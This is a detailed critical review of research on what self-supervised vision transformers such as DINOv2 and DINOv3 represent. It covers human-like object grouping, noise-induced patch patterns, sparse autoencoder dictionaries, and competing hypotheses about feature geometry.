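Learning from motion is clearly useful, but DINOv3 does better at detection with larger networks. The comparison favours the motion method in one respect, because about 65 percent of its video was driving footage. The two methods also used different architectures. None of these tasks directly measures whether the network represents objects. The evidence for that is a set of example maps in which similarity stays within one object.

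The method removes human framing but introduces its own selection bias. Objects that are small, partly hidden or barely moving relative to their surroundings are less likely to form a group. A camera on a shelf, for example, might seldom form one. In a sample of 200 frames, even the improved groups covered only 16.6 percent of the foreground that an independent segmentation model found.

### Patches and human grouping

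A more direct test is whether a model groups patches together where people see one object. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, placed two dots on a photograph and asked 72 students whether they lay on the same object. Each of the 255 photographs had four pairs of dots, making 1,020 trials, with the distances between dots matched so that closeness alone could not give the answer. The students were right 90 percent of the time and answered faster when both dots were on one object, especially if the dots were close together.

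For each model, the researchers trained a small network to answer the same question from the final patch tokens under the two dots, using about 30,000 other dot pairs. They trained a second network to predict how long people took. The last column divides the correlation between predicted and actual times by 0.42, the correlation between two halves of the participants.

| Model | Training | Same or different, percent correct | Reaction times |
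|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | no labels | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 transformer | no labels | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 convolutional | copies DINOv3 | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Masked autoencoder | no labels | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| DINO transformer | no labels | 76.5 | 0.71 |
| Transformer, larger ImageNet | labels | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | labels | 70.6 | 0.59 |
| Convolutional, larger ImageNet | labels | 67.4 | 0.56 |
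| Convolutional, ImageNet | labels | 60.0 | 0.47 |

Adeli and colleagues conclude that the DINO objective gives the best match with people, but the table supports a narrower claim. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had far more training images than most of the other models, and the original DINO did worse than the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden pixels. On ImageNet alone, DINO beat labelled training by about 6 points. The networks that read the tokens also learned from human outlines, so the test measures what someone can extract from the tokens with labels.

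The researchers therefore also measured similarity without training anything. They compared the patch under the central dot with every other patch and calculated how often a patch on the same object was more similar to it than a patch elsewhere. Models that scored higher on this measure predicted reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the nine models.

A retraining experiment by Adeli and colleagues supports the idea that these similarities matter. They took transformers trained with labels and retrained the last block to match DINOv3's table of patch similarities while still classifying ImageNet. The models' reaction-time scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70, and their classification accuracy did not differ from that of models retrained without the table. Matching DINOv3's class token, its summary of the whole image, instead of the table brought no improvement, so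 the benefit came from the relations between patches.

### A pattern on pure noise

However, similarity between patches does not always come from the image. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave DINO models white noise, in which every pixel is random and independent of its neighbours. They collected the patches' keys from the last layer and looked for the directions along which the keys varied most. The values along these directions formed smooth waves across the image in DINOv3 and grid-like patterns in DINOv2, even though noise has no layout and the values should differ at random from patch to patch. The researchers call this pareidolia, after the human tendency to see faces and other meaningful patterns in random shapes.

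The pattern hardly depends on the noise image. In the middle-sized DINOv3, 96 percent of the response, measured by squared size, was the same from one noise image to the next. Thirteen of the 768 directions carry the pattern, and on real photographs they account for 65 percent of the variation between patches. In DINOv2, 62 directions account for 53 percent.

This matters for methods that find objects by comparing patches directly. Lin and colleagues used one that divides the patches into two groups by similarity and draws a box around the object. The box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a human-drawn box is at least 0.5. With DINOv3, the method drew the same box on each of 50 noise images.

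| Middle-sized model | Share of noise response that recurs | Objects found, percent | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.20 | 68.7 | – |
| DINOv2 | 0.75 | 47.7 | 65.4 |
| DINOv3 | 0.96 | 42.5 | 68.1 |

The correction requires no training. It measures the variance of each pattern direction on one noise image and shrinks that direction until its variance equals the median of the rest. For example, a direction with 100 times the median variance is multiplied by √(1/100) = 0.1. The same factors then apply to every photograph. Shrinking an equal number of random directions didn't help, so the improvement depends on which directions are shrunk.

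Lin and colleagues also added DINOv3's pattern to the keys of the original DINO, and the original's success rate fell to DINOv3's level. The rate fell just as far when they shuffled the pattern's values among the patches. The damage therefore comes from how much of the variation these directions take up, not from the waves.

These results seem to conflict with those of Adeli and colleagues, who ranked DINOv3 first. This is probably partly because a trained readout can learn to ignore the pattern, while the object-finding method gives every direction equal weight. That doesn't explain DINOv3's high score on the untrained similarity measure, but that measure uses the final patch tokens rather than the keys, and it starts from a patch already known to be on an object. A smooth pattern could even raise the score by making nearby patches similar, since they often belong to the same object. Neither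 study tests this. The pattern may also affect colour maps from PCA, since PCA selects the directions with the most variation.

The likely cause is DINOv2's added task of predicting hidden patches. Across 24 models, the recurring share of the noise response was 0.48 to 0.96 in those trained with such a task and 0.08 to 0.24 in those trained only to match whole crops. To isolate the cause, Lin and colleagues trained two small transformers on the same 100 ImageNet categories, one with the patch task and one without. The one with the task developed the strong pattern within 10 passes through the data. By the end of training, its success rate at finding objects in photographs was 5.6 percentage points lower than the other model's, but it classified more photographs correctly by nearest neighbours (69.7 percent against 66.3).

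## A dictionary of 32,000 concepts from DINOv2

Comparing patch tokens shows which patches a DINO model represents similarly, but not what those patches have in common. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to list what DINOv2's tokens contain. They trained a sparse autoencoder to express each token as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of 32,000. They call each entry a concept, but they examined only a small part of the dictionary closely, so "dictionary feature" is the safer term. The method relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and their results led them to doubt part of it.

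### The linear representation hypothesis

Each token in the model they studied, a middle-sized DINOv2, is a list of 768 numbers. If each number stood for one property, a token could represent only 768 properties. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network gets round this limit by giving each feature a direction that runs across all the numbers. A token *a* is then a weighted sum:

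*a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c*

Each *d* is a unit vector in the direction of one feature, and each *z* is that feature's activation. The hypothesis requires that there are many more features (*c*) than dimensions, that any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and that only a few activations are nonzero for any one token.

A 768-dimensional space can contain at most 768 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to each other, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Fel and colleagues searched numerically for the most even way to spread out 32,000 directions and found an arrangement in which every pair is within four degrees of a right angle.

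Sparsity matters because directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other. Suppose a "lens" feature has an activation of 1, and a probe reads it by taking the dot product of the token and the lens direction. Every other active feature adds an error equal to its own activation times its cosine with that direction. With seven other features at an activation of 1 and cosines of 0.05, the error is at most 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, and the lens is still easy to detect. With 200 others, the error could reach 10, far more than the lens activation itself.

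This kind of packing is called superposition. *Playing with Vision Embeddings* (Jensen, 2026) illustrates it with a small network that must represent ten classes of handwritten digit in two dimensions. During training, the ten classes spread out until each had its own direction. The example shows that a network can fit more features than dimensions, but it doesn't meet the second condition, because ten evenly spaced directions in a plane are only 36 degrees apart.

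Jensen also trained a sparse autoencoder on the smallest DINOv3 model, which summarises an image in 384 numbers, and obtained about 12,000 directions. He then adjusted the pixels of a picture until the model's output pointed in a chosen direction. One direction produced corn kernels and another a triumphal arch, and combining them produced an arch made of corn. This is consistent with the idea that features add up, but it is a single example that he chose to display.

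### How the sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is correct, finding a model's features means finding the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. An encoder multiplies a token by learned weights to get 32,000 scores, then sets all but the largest scores to zero. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by its dictionary entry and adds up the results. Training changes the encoder and the dictionary, but not DINOv2, to bring this sum closer to the original token.

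Fel and colleagues write the goal as

*minimise ‖A − ZD‖², subject to Z ≥ 0, at most k non-zero values in each row of Z, and every entry of D in conv(A)*

*A* is a table with one row for each token, *D* is the dictionary, and *Z* contains the activations. Fel and colleagues minimise the squared error of the reconstruction, as Olshausen and Field did in 1996. Olshausen and Field used a penalty to discourage the use of many patterns, whereas Fel and colleagues set a fixed limit, *k* = 8.

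The condition *Z* ≥ 0 means that the decoder can add an entry but never subtract it. An activation therefore measures how much of something is present, and a negative activation can't be used to represent the absence of a lens, for example. If the model used a single direction for brightness, from black to white, the dictionary would need two entries pointing in opposite directions to describe it.

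The last condition keeps each entry inside the convex hull of the real tokens, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Suppose each token had only two numbers and the data consisted of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An entry could be (0.7, 0.6), because that is 0.4 of the first token plus 0.3 of each of the others. The point (3, −1) lies outside the triangle formed by the three tokens, so it could not be an entry.

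An ordinary sparse autoencoder can put its dictionary entries anywhere. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which introduced the convex-hull condition, reports that small changes in the training data can then produce a considerably different dictionary. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the data less accurately. Tying the entries to real tokens makes the dictionary more stable and keeps the sparse autoencoder's accuracy. Fel and colleagues had about 365 million tokens, too many to average directly, so they used K-means to find 128,000 cluster centres and made each entry a weighted average of those.

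Training the autoencoder took 50 passes through 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The resulting dictionary accounts for more than 88 percent of the variation in the tokens. The part it misses, up to 12 percent, may still be important to the model.

### The arithmetic for one photograph

Given a photograph of a camera on a table, DINOv2 divides it into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and adds a class token and four register tokens. None of these five tokens belongs to a patch. The model's designers added the register tokens to give the model somewhere to process information about the whole image.

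| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 256 + 1 + 4 | 261 |
| Numbers in the representation | 261 × 768 | 200,448 |
| Places where a dictionary feature could be active | 261 × 32,000 | 8,352,000 |
| Activations at 8 per token | 261 × 8 | 2,088 |
| Dictionary entries per dimension | 32,000 / 768 | about 42 |

The camera photograph has at most 2,088 activations, so at least 99.975 percent of the possible ones are zero. (The autoencoder applies the limit to a batch of tokens as a whole, so a complicated photograph can exceed 2,088 if others stay under it.) Even if every activation came from a different entry, the photograph would use less than 7 percent of the dictionary. Neighbouring patches often show the same thing and would share entries, which makes the description shorter still. A person could read through this description, but not through 200,448 numbers that mean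 little individually.

### How much a feature matters for a task

To find out which features are useful for what, Fel and colleagues used linear probes trained for three tasks: naming the object in a photograph, labelling each region (segmentation), and estimating how far away each part of the scene is. Since the tokens are approximately *ZD*, a probe with weights *W* gives the scores

*A Wᵀ ≈ (ZD) Wᵀ = Z (D Wᵀ)*

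The table *D Wᵀ* shows how much one unit of each dictionary feature raises or lowers each score. A feature's importance for a score is this effect multiplied by the feature's average activation.

For example, suppose a lens feature is active at 10 of the 261 tokens with a strength of 3. Its average activation is 30 / 261 ≈ 0.11. If each unit raises the "camera" score by 2, its importance is about 0.23. A second feature is active at 180 tokens with a strength of 1, an average of 0.69, and each unit raises the score by 0.5. Its importance is about 0.34, so it contributes more than the lens feature. The ranking favours widespread features, but this is fair because the classifier that Fel and colleagues describe averages the patch tokens too.

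In a linear probe, removing a feature changes the score by exactly that feature's contribution. Importance therefore has a clear causal meaning for the probe, but not for DINOv2, which was trained without any of these tasks.

The three tasks drew on largely different features. Classification used the widest range, probably because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the probe computes a separate score for each. For every task, the 100 most important features pointed in more similar directions than randomly chosen features did, and they covered fewer dimensions.

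### Boundaries, depth and the whole scene

The 50 most important features for segmentation were all active along the edges of objects, such as an animal's ears or the outline of a tower, and formed a tight cluster in the dictionary. In the conference version of the paper, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) state that segmentation relies "exclusively" on such features, but a ranking of the top 50 can't support that. A probe needs more than an outline to classify the region inside it as a tower or a tree, so either the boundary features also carry information about the kind of object or the probe gets that information from features lower in the ranking.

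For depth, the researchers altered the photographs in five ways and recorded how the 100 most relevant features changed. They found three groups.

| Depth cue | What the features respond to | Changes that affected them most |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | lines that converge with distance | warping the picture; keeping only its fine detail |
| Shadow | soft gradients of light and cast shadows | a local median filter, which suppresses shadows |
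| Texture | transitions between sharp and smooth areas | blurring; the median filter |

People also use these cues when they look at a flat picture, and DINOv2 never received any information about distance. The groups are less distinct than they appear in the table. In a blog post about the work, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that most of the depth features respond to a mixture of cues and only some are strongly selective. The changes to the photographs are also imprecise. A median filter removes fine texture as well as shadows, so a feature that is sensitive to it may not be detecting shadows.

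The researchers also measured how evenly each feature's activation is spread across the 261 tokens. They averaged the activation at each position over 1.4 million photographs and calculated the entropy of the result. A feature equally active everywhere has an entropy of about 8 bits, while one equally active on the four register tokens and nowhere else has an entropy of 2 bits. Most features were spread widely, but hundreds were active only on the register tokens, and one was active only on the class token.

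The register features seem to describe the picture as a whole. They respond to lighting, motion blur, artistic style, and lens effects such as wide-angle distortion and shallow depth of field. Whether a lens-effect feature is active could therefore depend on how a photograph was taken rather than on what it shows.

None of the features that Fel and colleagues describe detects cameras or lenses as objects. The documentation of the Kempner Institute's *DinoVision* (2025), a public website for browsing the dictionary, doesn't mention one either. Visitors can click on a feature or enter its number to see example images and a map of where it is active. The site's data file records how often each feature is active and which others are active with it, but has no field for names. The 32,000 features could include one for cameras, but someone would have to find it by looking at examples and then test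 it.

### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

For many ImageNet classes, the most important features for classification included one for the object or a part of it and another that was active almost everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call the second kind "Elsewhere" concepts. In pictures of rabbits, the Elsewhere feature was active on the grass and sky around the rabbit and stopped at its outline.

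A feature that is active on grass and sky can depend on an animal elsewhere in the picture. The researchers found this by covering random parts of a photograph and measuring the feature's activation, using 8,000 masked versions for each explanation. For each place in the picture, they averaged the activation over the versions in which that place was visible. The average was highest for the animal, even though the feature was not active there. When the animal was hidden, the feature was no longer active on the background.

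This is possible because attention passes information between tokens, so by the last layer the token for a patch of grass can also record that there is a rabbit somewhere in the picture.

Elsewhere features are easy to misname by the usual method, which is to collect the images that activate a feature most and highlight where it is active. If there were such a feature for cameras, its top images might show cameras on tables, in hands and on shelves, with the table, hand or shelf highlighted and the camera left dark. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the feature detects surfaces around objects, or that a classifier using it relies on the background. A tool that displayed only the highlighted patches would not show the camera. Network dissection would also fail, because the active area would hardly overlap the outlined camera. A feature does not necessarily describe the place where it is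 active, so people also need masking to test which pixels the activation depends on.

It is less certain what the features represent. Fel and colleagues first interpreted them as a form of negation, "not the object, but the object exists". In the conference version, they also mention that evidence for the object might simply spread over the surrounding tokens. The masking experiment is consistent with both interpretations. The autoencoder itself might also cause the gap over the object. It allows only about 8 features per token, and on the rabbit, features for ears, fur and eyes could fill all of them. A general "rabbit in this picture" feature would then be left out there, even if the model computes it at every token.

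The researchers suggest that spreading the evidence makes classification more robust, because a classifier that averages all the patches can still find evidence of an object when part of it is covered. That could explain why the classifier uses these features, but not why they formed, since DINOv2 finished training before the classifier existed. The researchers also illustrate the pattern with a few animals and don't report the share of classes in which it occurs.

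### Where the dictionary departs from the hypothesis

As the linear representation hypothesis predicts, the dictionary's entries are spread across many units instead of lining up with single ones, and most pairs of entries are close to perpendicular. Other findings fit the hypothesis less well.

Three features were active throughout the dataset. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. They are consistent with the sparsity condition, which limits how many features are active at a token, not how often each feature is active. But under the hypothesis, features are usually expected to be active only in particular contexts, and position is relevant in every picture.

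The entries are also less evenly spread than the second condition requires. They pointed in random directions at the start of training, and training moved them closer together instead of further apart towards the even arrangement that the researchers had calculated. Some formed tight clusters, and the entries as a whole concentrated on a limited number of dimensions. A few pairs, such as vertical and horizontal lines or white and black shirts, pointed in almost exactly opposite directions.

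I think the choice of autoencoder may account for part of this uneven spread. Its activations can't be negative, so it needs pairs of opposite entries, as in the brightness example. The convex-hull condition also makes each entry an average of real tokens. Such averages can't be more spread out than the tokens, so if the tokens vary mainly along a few directions, the entries will too. Fel and colleagues add that any method has to put more entries where the data vary most to keep the squared error low. The uneven spread is real, but it could come from the tokens and not be evidence of how the model arranges its features.

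They also tested whether features that are often active together point in similar directions. The correlation was weak, at 0.28, so shared use accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in similarity. Even this may overstate the connection, since the reconstruction method itself could produce a positive correlation. So if DINOv2 had one feature for lenses and another for shutter buttons, there would be little reason to expect the two features to point in similar directions just because lenses and shutter buttons appear in the same photographs.

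The last departure concerns the tokens of a single image. A few directions describe most of the differences between them, and the tokens change gradually from one patch to the next, with larger changes at the edges of objects. The similar positions of neighbouring patches do not seem to fully explain this smoothness. The researchers trained a probe to read each token's position from its representation. It was almost perfectly accurate up to the eighth layer, but by the last layers only a two-dimensional trace of position remained. When they removed the directions that carry position, the colour maps still showed smooth regions that followed the objects. The pattern that Lin and colleagues found on random noise might still affect these maps, although removing position may reduce it.

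### Concepts as regions

Fel and colleagues propose a different geometry, which they call the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It starts from archetypes, fixed points in the representation that stand for clear examples, such as a rabbit among animals or brown among colours. The archetypes fall into groups. A token takes a weighted average within each of a few groups, then adds the averages together:

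*x = Σ_{i ∈ S} z_i A_i*

Here *A_i* is a group of archetypes, *S* is the small set of groups that the token uses, and the weights in each *z_i* are never negative and add up to 1. For example, a patch of a folding camera might be 0.8 "camera", 0.1 "clock" and 0.1 "suitcase" in a group for object types, plus 0.3 "left" and 0.7 "right" in a group for position.

The averages within one group fill a region with the group's archetypes at its corners. Adding one point from each region, in every possible combination, gives the Minkowski sum of the regions. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment is a rectangle.

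Under the linear hypothesis, a token can become more camera-like without limit by moving further along the camera direction. The new hypothesis instead treats the concept as a region around the archetype, which is the most camera-like point a token can reach. Fel and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who describes concepts as convex regions in a space of qualities. A convex region includes everything between any two of its members, so any shade between two shades of brown is also brown.

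### Evidence for the alternative

The best argument for the hypothesis is mathematical. Because an attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, its output lies in their convex hull. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the hulls. Fel and colleagues prove this, and also prove that multiplying by fixed weights or adding a constant preserves the structure.

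The proof doesn't establish the full hypothesis. The hypothesis requires fixed archetypes, but a head computes its value vectors from the image it is processing, so the corners of the region change from one image to the next. The hypothesis also requires each token to use only a few groups, but every head contributes to every token. Finally, the proof omits the rest of the transformer layer, which adds the result of attention to the token's earlier value and applies a further nonlinear step.

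The researchers also present three observations from ImageNet photographs. In one, they moved in a straight line from one token to another and soon reached points far from any real token. Paths through a chain of neighbouring tokens stayed close to real ones. This is weak support for the hypothesis, since a path made of real tokens will almost inevitably stay close to them. The straight-line result is even a problem for the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The researchers can reply that different images use different groups, which would leave gaps between the regions, but then the observation is no longer evidence for their account over others with gaps.

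In another test, about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder did, or better. But the tokens of one image vary along only a few directions, so many theories would predict that a few well-placed points could describe them. The comparison also favors the archetypes, because each set of ten has to describe only one image, while the autoencoder's dictionary has to cover 1.4 million.

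Finally, the archetypes tended to be active in groups, as the hypothesis predicts. To show the groups, the researchers first clustered the archetypes, which places similar ones side by side and would bring out some grouping in most data. The activations of the 32,000 dictionary features showed no such clear groups.

Fel and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and compatible with several geometries. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the linear hypothesis and don't claim to have refuted it. All their evidence comes from one DINOv2 model.

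The hypothesis makes a testable prediction about steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to a model's representation. If concepts are regions, the effect should grow until the representation reaches the archetype, then level off or reverse. Fel and colleagues point out that earlier steering studies reported both outcomes. But a large enough push in any direction takes a network outside the range it was trained on, so the linear hypothesis could also explain these results. A sharper test would be to move a token towards an archetype and check whether the effect levels off at the archetype.

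If the hypothesis is right, it also limits what anyone can learn from the tokens of one layer, because different sets of regions can have the same Minkowski sum. A rectangle four units wide is the sum of a vertical segment and a horizontal one of length 4, but it is also the sum of the same vertical segment and two horizontal ones of lengths 1 and 3. The rectangle alone doesn't show which segments produced it. In the same way, the final tokens would not show whether the model has one group of archetypes for cameras or separate groups for their shape and material. Fel and colleagues suggest also using the attention weights and earlier layers, which contain the separate pieces before the model adds them together.

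## Whether dictionary features or neurons are the right units to read

Fel and colleagues described DINOv2 using a dictionary of 32,000 entries. Those entries belong to a second model, an autoencoder, which would have produced different entries with different settings. DINOv2 also has its own units, or neurons, and Bau and colleagues found units for trees and doors in image generators without using a dictionary. Researchers turned to dictionaries because many single units seem to respond to unrelated things. In 2026, three groups tested vision dictionaries, and a researcher who had helped make the case against single units changed his mind.

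### Why single neurons fell out of favour

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example, according to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This neuron's activity alone doesn't show which of the two is in the picture.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent cats as (1, 0), cars as (0, 1) and lenses as (0.7, 0.7). Each neuron then responds to two things, but later layers can still distinguish all three if a picture shows only one of them. A picture with both a cat and a car gives (1, 1), which points in the same direction as a lens, so superposition works best for features that rarely appear together.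 If networks do this, a dictionary with one entry for each of the three directions describes the layer better than its two neurons do.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. With two neurons and only two features, cats might set the neurons to (0.7, 0.7) and cars to (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds to both, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that dictionary methods can also recover interpretable features without superposition, so their success doesn't prove that a network uses it.

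### Comparing features with human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries on photographs whose contents people had already annotated. CUB contains birds annotated with 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and COCO contains everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the class tokens of DINOv2, which learned without labels, and of CLIP, which learned from captions. They compared four ways of enforcing sparsity and dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096 entries.

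For each attribute, they looked for features that were active on the photographs with that attribute and inactive on the rest. They scored each match by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

Klotz and colleagues let up to three features stand for one attribute, because a single feature may be active on only some of the images with that attribute. These groups matched the annotations better than single features did. In an invented example, a collection has 100 photographs of cameras. One feature is active only on 40 taken from the front, and another only on 40 taken from the side. Each feature alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57. Together they cover 80 photographs, and their F1 is 0.89.

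Their method counts a group of features as active if any one of them is active. This suits the camera example but can't express a combination. If a dictionary has one feature for stripes and another for bellies, "striped belly" requires both at once, and the method would miss it. So some of the poor matches may come from the matching rule rather than the dictionary.

A match could also come from things that accompany the attribute, such as the background. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. It changed a bird's belly from solid to striped, for example, or removed an umbrella from a street. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 of birds and 2,534 of scenes. When people reviewed the scenes that had passed an automatic test, they rejected 36 percent, mostly because part of the object was still there.

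The score for the edited pairs is

*Δ_add − Δ_rem*

*Δ_add* is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, and *Δ_rem* is the same for the removed one. Each feature counts as either on or off. Suppose the bird's belly changes from solid to striped in 100 image pairs. If the "striped" features turn on in 40 pairs and off in 5, *Δ_add* is 0.35. If the "solid" features turn off in 30 pairs and on in 10, *Δ_rem* is −0.20, and the score is 0.55 out of a possible 2.

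For CLIP, these two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. With one common method, TopK, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better, up to 2,048 entries, but their response to the edited birds peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four methods responded less well to edits at the largest sizes, even though their matches had improved or held steady. Overfitting doesn't explain the result for scenes, because the autoencoders kept getting better at reconstructing new scenes as their dictionaries grew. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They report that larger dictionaries can also respond less well to edits in DINOv2, but they analyse CLIP in more detail.

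This is a reason for caution about the much larger dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained for DINOv2, but not direct evidence against that dictionary, since they used patch tokens from far more photographs.

Klotz and colleagues also tested whether popular scores distinguish a trained dictionary from a meaningless one. They scored trained autoencoders for CLIP, an autoencoder with random weights, and random activations. Their own matching and editing scores were clearly lower for the last two, and the editing score fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to each other, changed little. Another score, which measures whether pictures keep the same neighbours after encoding, was higher for the autoencoder with random weights than for the trained ones. Good results on measures like these last two are therefore weak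 evidence that a dictionary has found concepts.

### Predicting where a feature is active

A score could instead measure whether someone can predict a feature's activation from a description of it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* tested 21 people on this task for two features, and also automated it. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4 by 4 grid on a photograph. From the captions and activations for five photographs that strongly activate a feature, a language model infers a description of what the feature responds to. It then uses that description to predict the activations in ten other photographs, five of them random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the description is useless.

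The researchers compared DINOv2 with SigLIP, which learned from captions, and with a transformer trained with labels (ViT). The table averages their scores over three photo collections. It includes a standard autoencoder, a TopK autoencoder, and a matching pursuit autoencoder, which picks entries one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over.

| Autoencoder | Features active at once | DINOv2 | ViT, labels | SigLIP, captions |
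|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 50% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| TopK | about 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Every autoencoder accounted for at least 89 percent of the variation in the representations, so accurate reconstruction didn't guarantee that the language model could predict the features. The label-free model did about as well as the others, and had the highest average with matching pursuit. On the two features from the study with people, the language model scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Both features were much easier to predict than the average feature in any dictionary.

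The researchers also compared these scores with other common measures and found that most pairs correlated moderately at best. They conclude that no single measure is enough to show that a dictionary is interpretable. One of the measures, the monosemanticity score, barely separated trained from random features in the test by Klotz and colleagues, so it is unsurprising that it did not correlate with the others.

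The experiment has a serious weakness as a test of the linear representation hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, only a few features are active at a time, but half of the standard autoencoders' features were active at once. The similarity between entries in their dictionaries was also the same, to four decimal places, for all three photo collections. Training would be unlikely to produce such a close match, which suggests that the entries stayed close to a common random starting point. The matching-pursuit dictionaries are sparse enough, but the hypothesis also requires nearly perpendicular entries, and some of theirs point in almost the same direction. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, they scored 0.84 to 0.99, compared with 0.21 to 0.31 for the standard autoencoders. The researchers count this trade-off against the hypothesis, although the standard autoencoders'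 low scores may only reflect their random start.

A low score can also result from captions that lack detail. If a feature responds to a particular kind of feather and the caption is only "brown texture", no language model could predict the feature's activation. The automatic scores did correlate with people's scores at 0.62, but the comparison used only 14 images, and the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.13 to 0.87.

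### Drawing the effect of a feature

Examples of what activates a feature are ambiguous when two properties always occur together. If every bird with pale tail feathers in the examples is also flying, the feature could represent either. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, addressed this by changing a feature and drawing the result. They took a patch token *h* in which a feature has activation *z*, and moved it along the feature's dictionary direction *w*:

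*h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w*

With *γ* = 1 the token stays the same, with *γ* = 0 the feature's contribution disappears, and with *γ* = 2 it doubles. The edit applied only to the patches where the feature was most active. A separate decoder, trained to turn patch tokens back into pictures, then produced the altered image. Increasing the feature in the bird example turned the tail white and left the rest of the bird much the same. This resembles the ablation and insertion experiments on generators, except that the model under study can't generate images without the separate decoder.

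To test whether the drawings help, the researchers gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, two new photographs and different kinds of evidence about a feature, then asked which photograph activated the feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. They tested 1,000 features, with five pairs of similar photographs for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for DINOv3 and then for SigLIP 2, which learned from captions.

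| Photographs | Written description | Strongly activating examples | Strong and weak examples | Strong and weak examples, and drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American birds | 62.8 / 59.8 | 66.3 / 61.0 | 73.0 / 67.9 | 74.8 / 69.2 |
| CUB birds | 59.0 / 59.1 | 64.3 / 63.1 | 70.3 / 69.7 | 71.4 / 71.1 |
| Cars | 61.5 / 61.4 | 67.4 / 65.5 | 73.2 / 69.4 | 74.3 / 71.0 |
| ImageNet | 74.1 / 71.1 | 74.7 / 71.8 | 76.9 / 73.5 | 76.2 / 73.9 |

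Adding the drawings improved seven of the eight results, but by less than 2 points. Adding weakly activating photographs, which takes almost no extra work, helped more in every case. DINOv3 had higher accuracy than SigLIP 2 in nearly every comparison, so training on captions gave no advantage here either. The researchers left out features with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background, which would exclude most of the "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found. The results therefore apply only to features that activate mostly on the object.

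The drawings are also an imperfect guide to what a feature does. Gu and colleagues found that the feature they were monitoring changed in the intended direction in 64.4 percent of cases for patch features and 87.0 percent for class-token features.

The decoder can't produce an image from the class token, so the researchers found the patch features that most influenced each class-token feature and changed them together. In DINOv3, which was trained without labels or captions, doing this for one class-token feature made car headlights taller and brighter in three different photographs. This intervention links the feature to a visible part, though three chosen examples don't show that the feature is selective.

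On average, the researchers had to combine more than 32 patch features to change a class-token feature more selectively than by following its gradient directly. In one bird example, the strongest contributors included features for colour and shape, but the largest was an Elsewhere feature, which is active in places that don't show the object. A single whole-image feature can therefore depend on many local features, including some outside the object.

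### Different dictionaries from the same data

All these tests take one dictionary as given, but training another from a different random start can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on the same data for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, and only about 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. This figure may not hold for vision models, and it varies with the type of autoencoder.

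Training rewards only accurate reconstructions that use few entries, and many dictionaries can meet that requirement about equally well. One run might divide photographs of cameras by whether the camera is seen from the front or the side, while another divides the same photographs by whether it is in someone's hands or on a tripod. Klotz and colleagues call the division of one concept among several entries feature splitting, and list two related problems. In absorption, a general camera feature fails to respond to folding cameras because a specialised feature covers them. In composition, cameras and their straps share one entry because they usually appear together.

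Better constraints can reduce this instability. The convex-hull rule from *Archetypal SAE*, which Fel and colleagues used for DINOv2, makes vision dictionaries more stable when the training data change slightly. The DINOv2 dictionary should therefore be easier to reproduce than the ones Paulo and Belrose studied, although they varied the random start rather than the training data.

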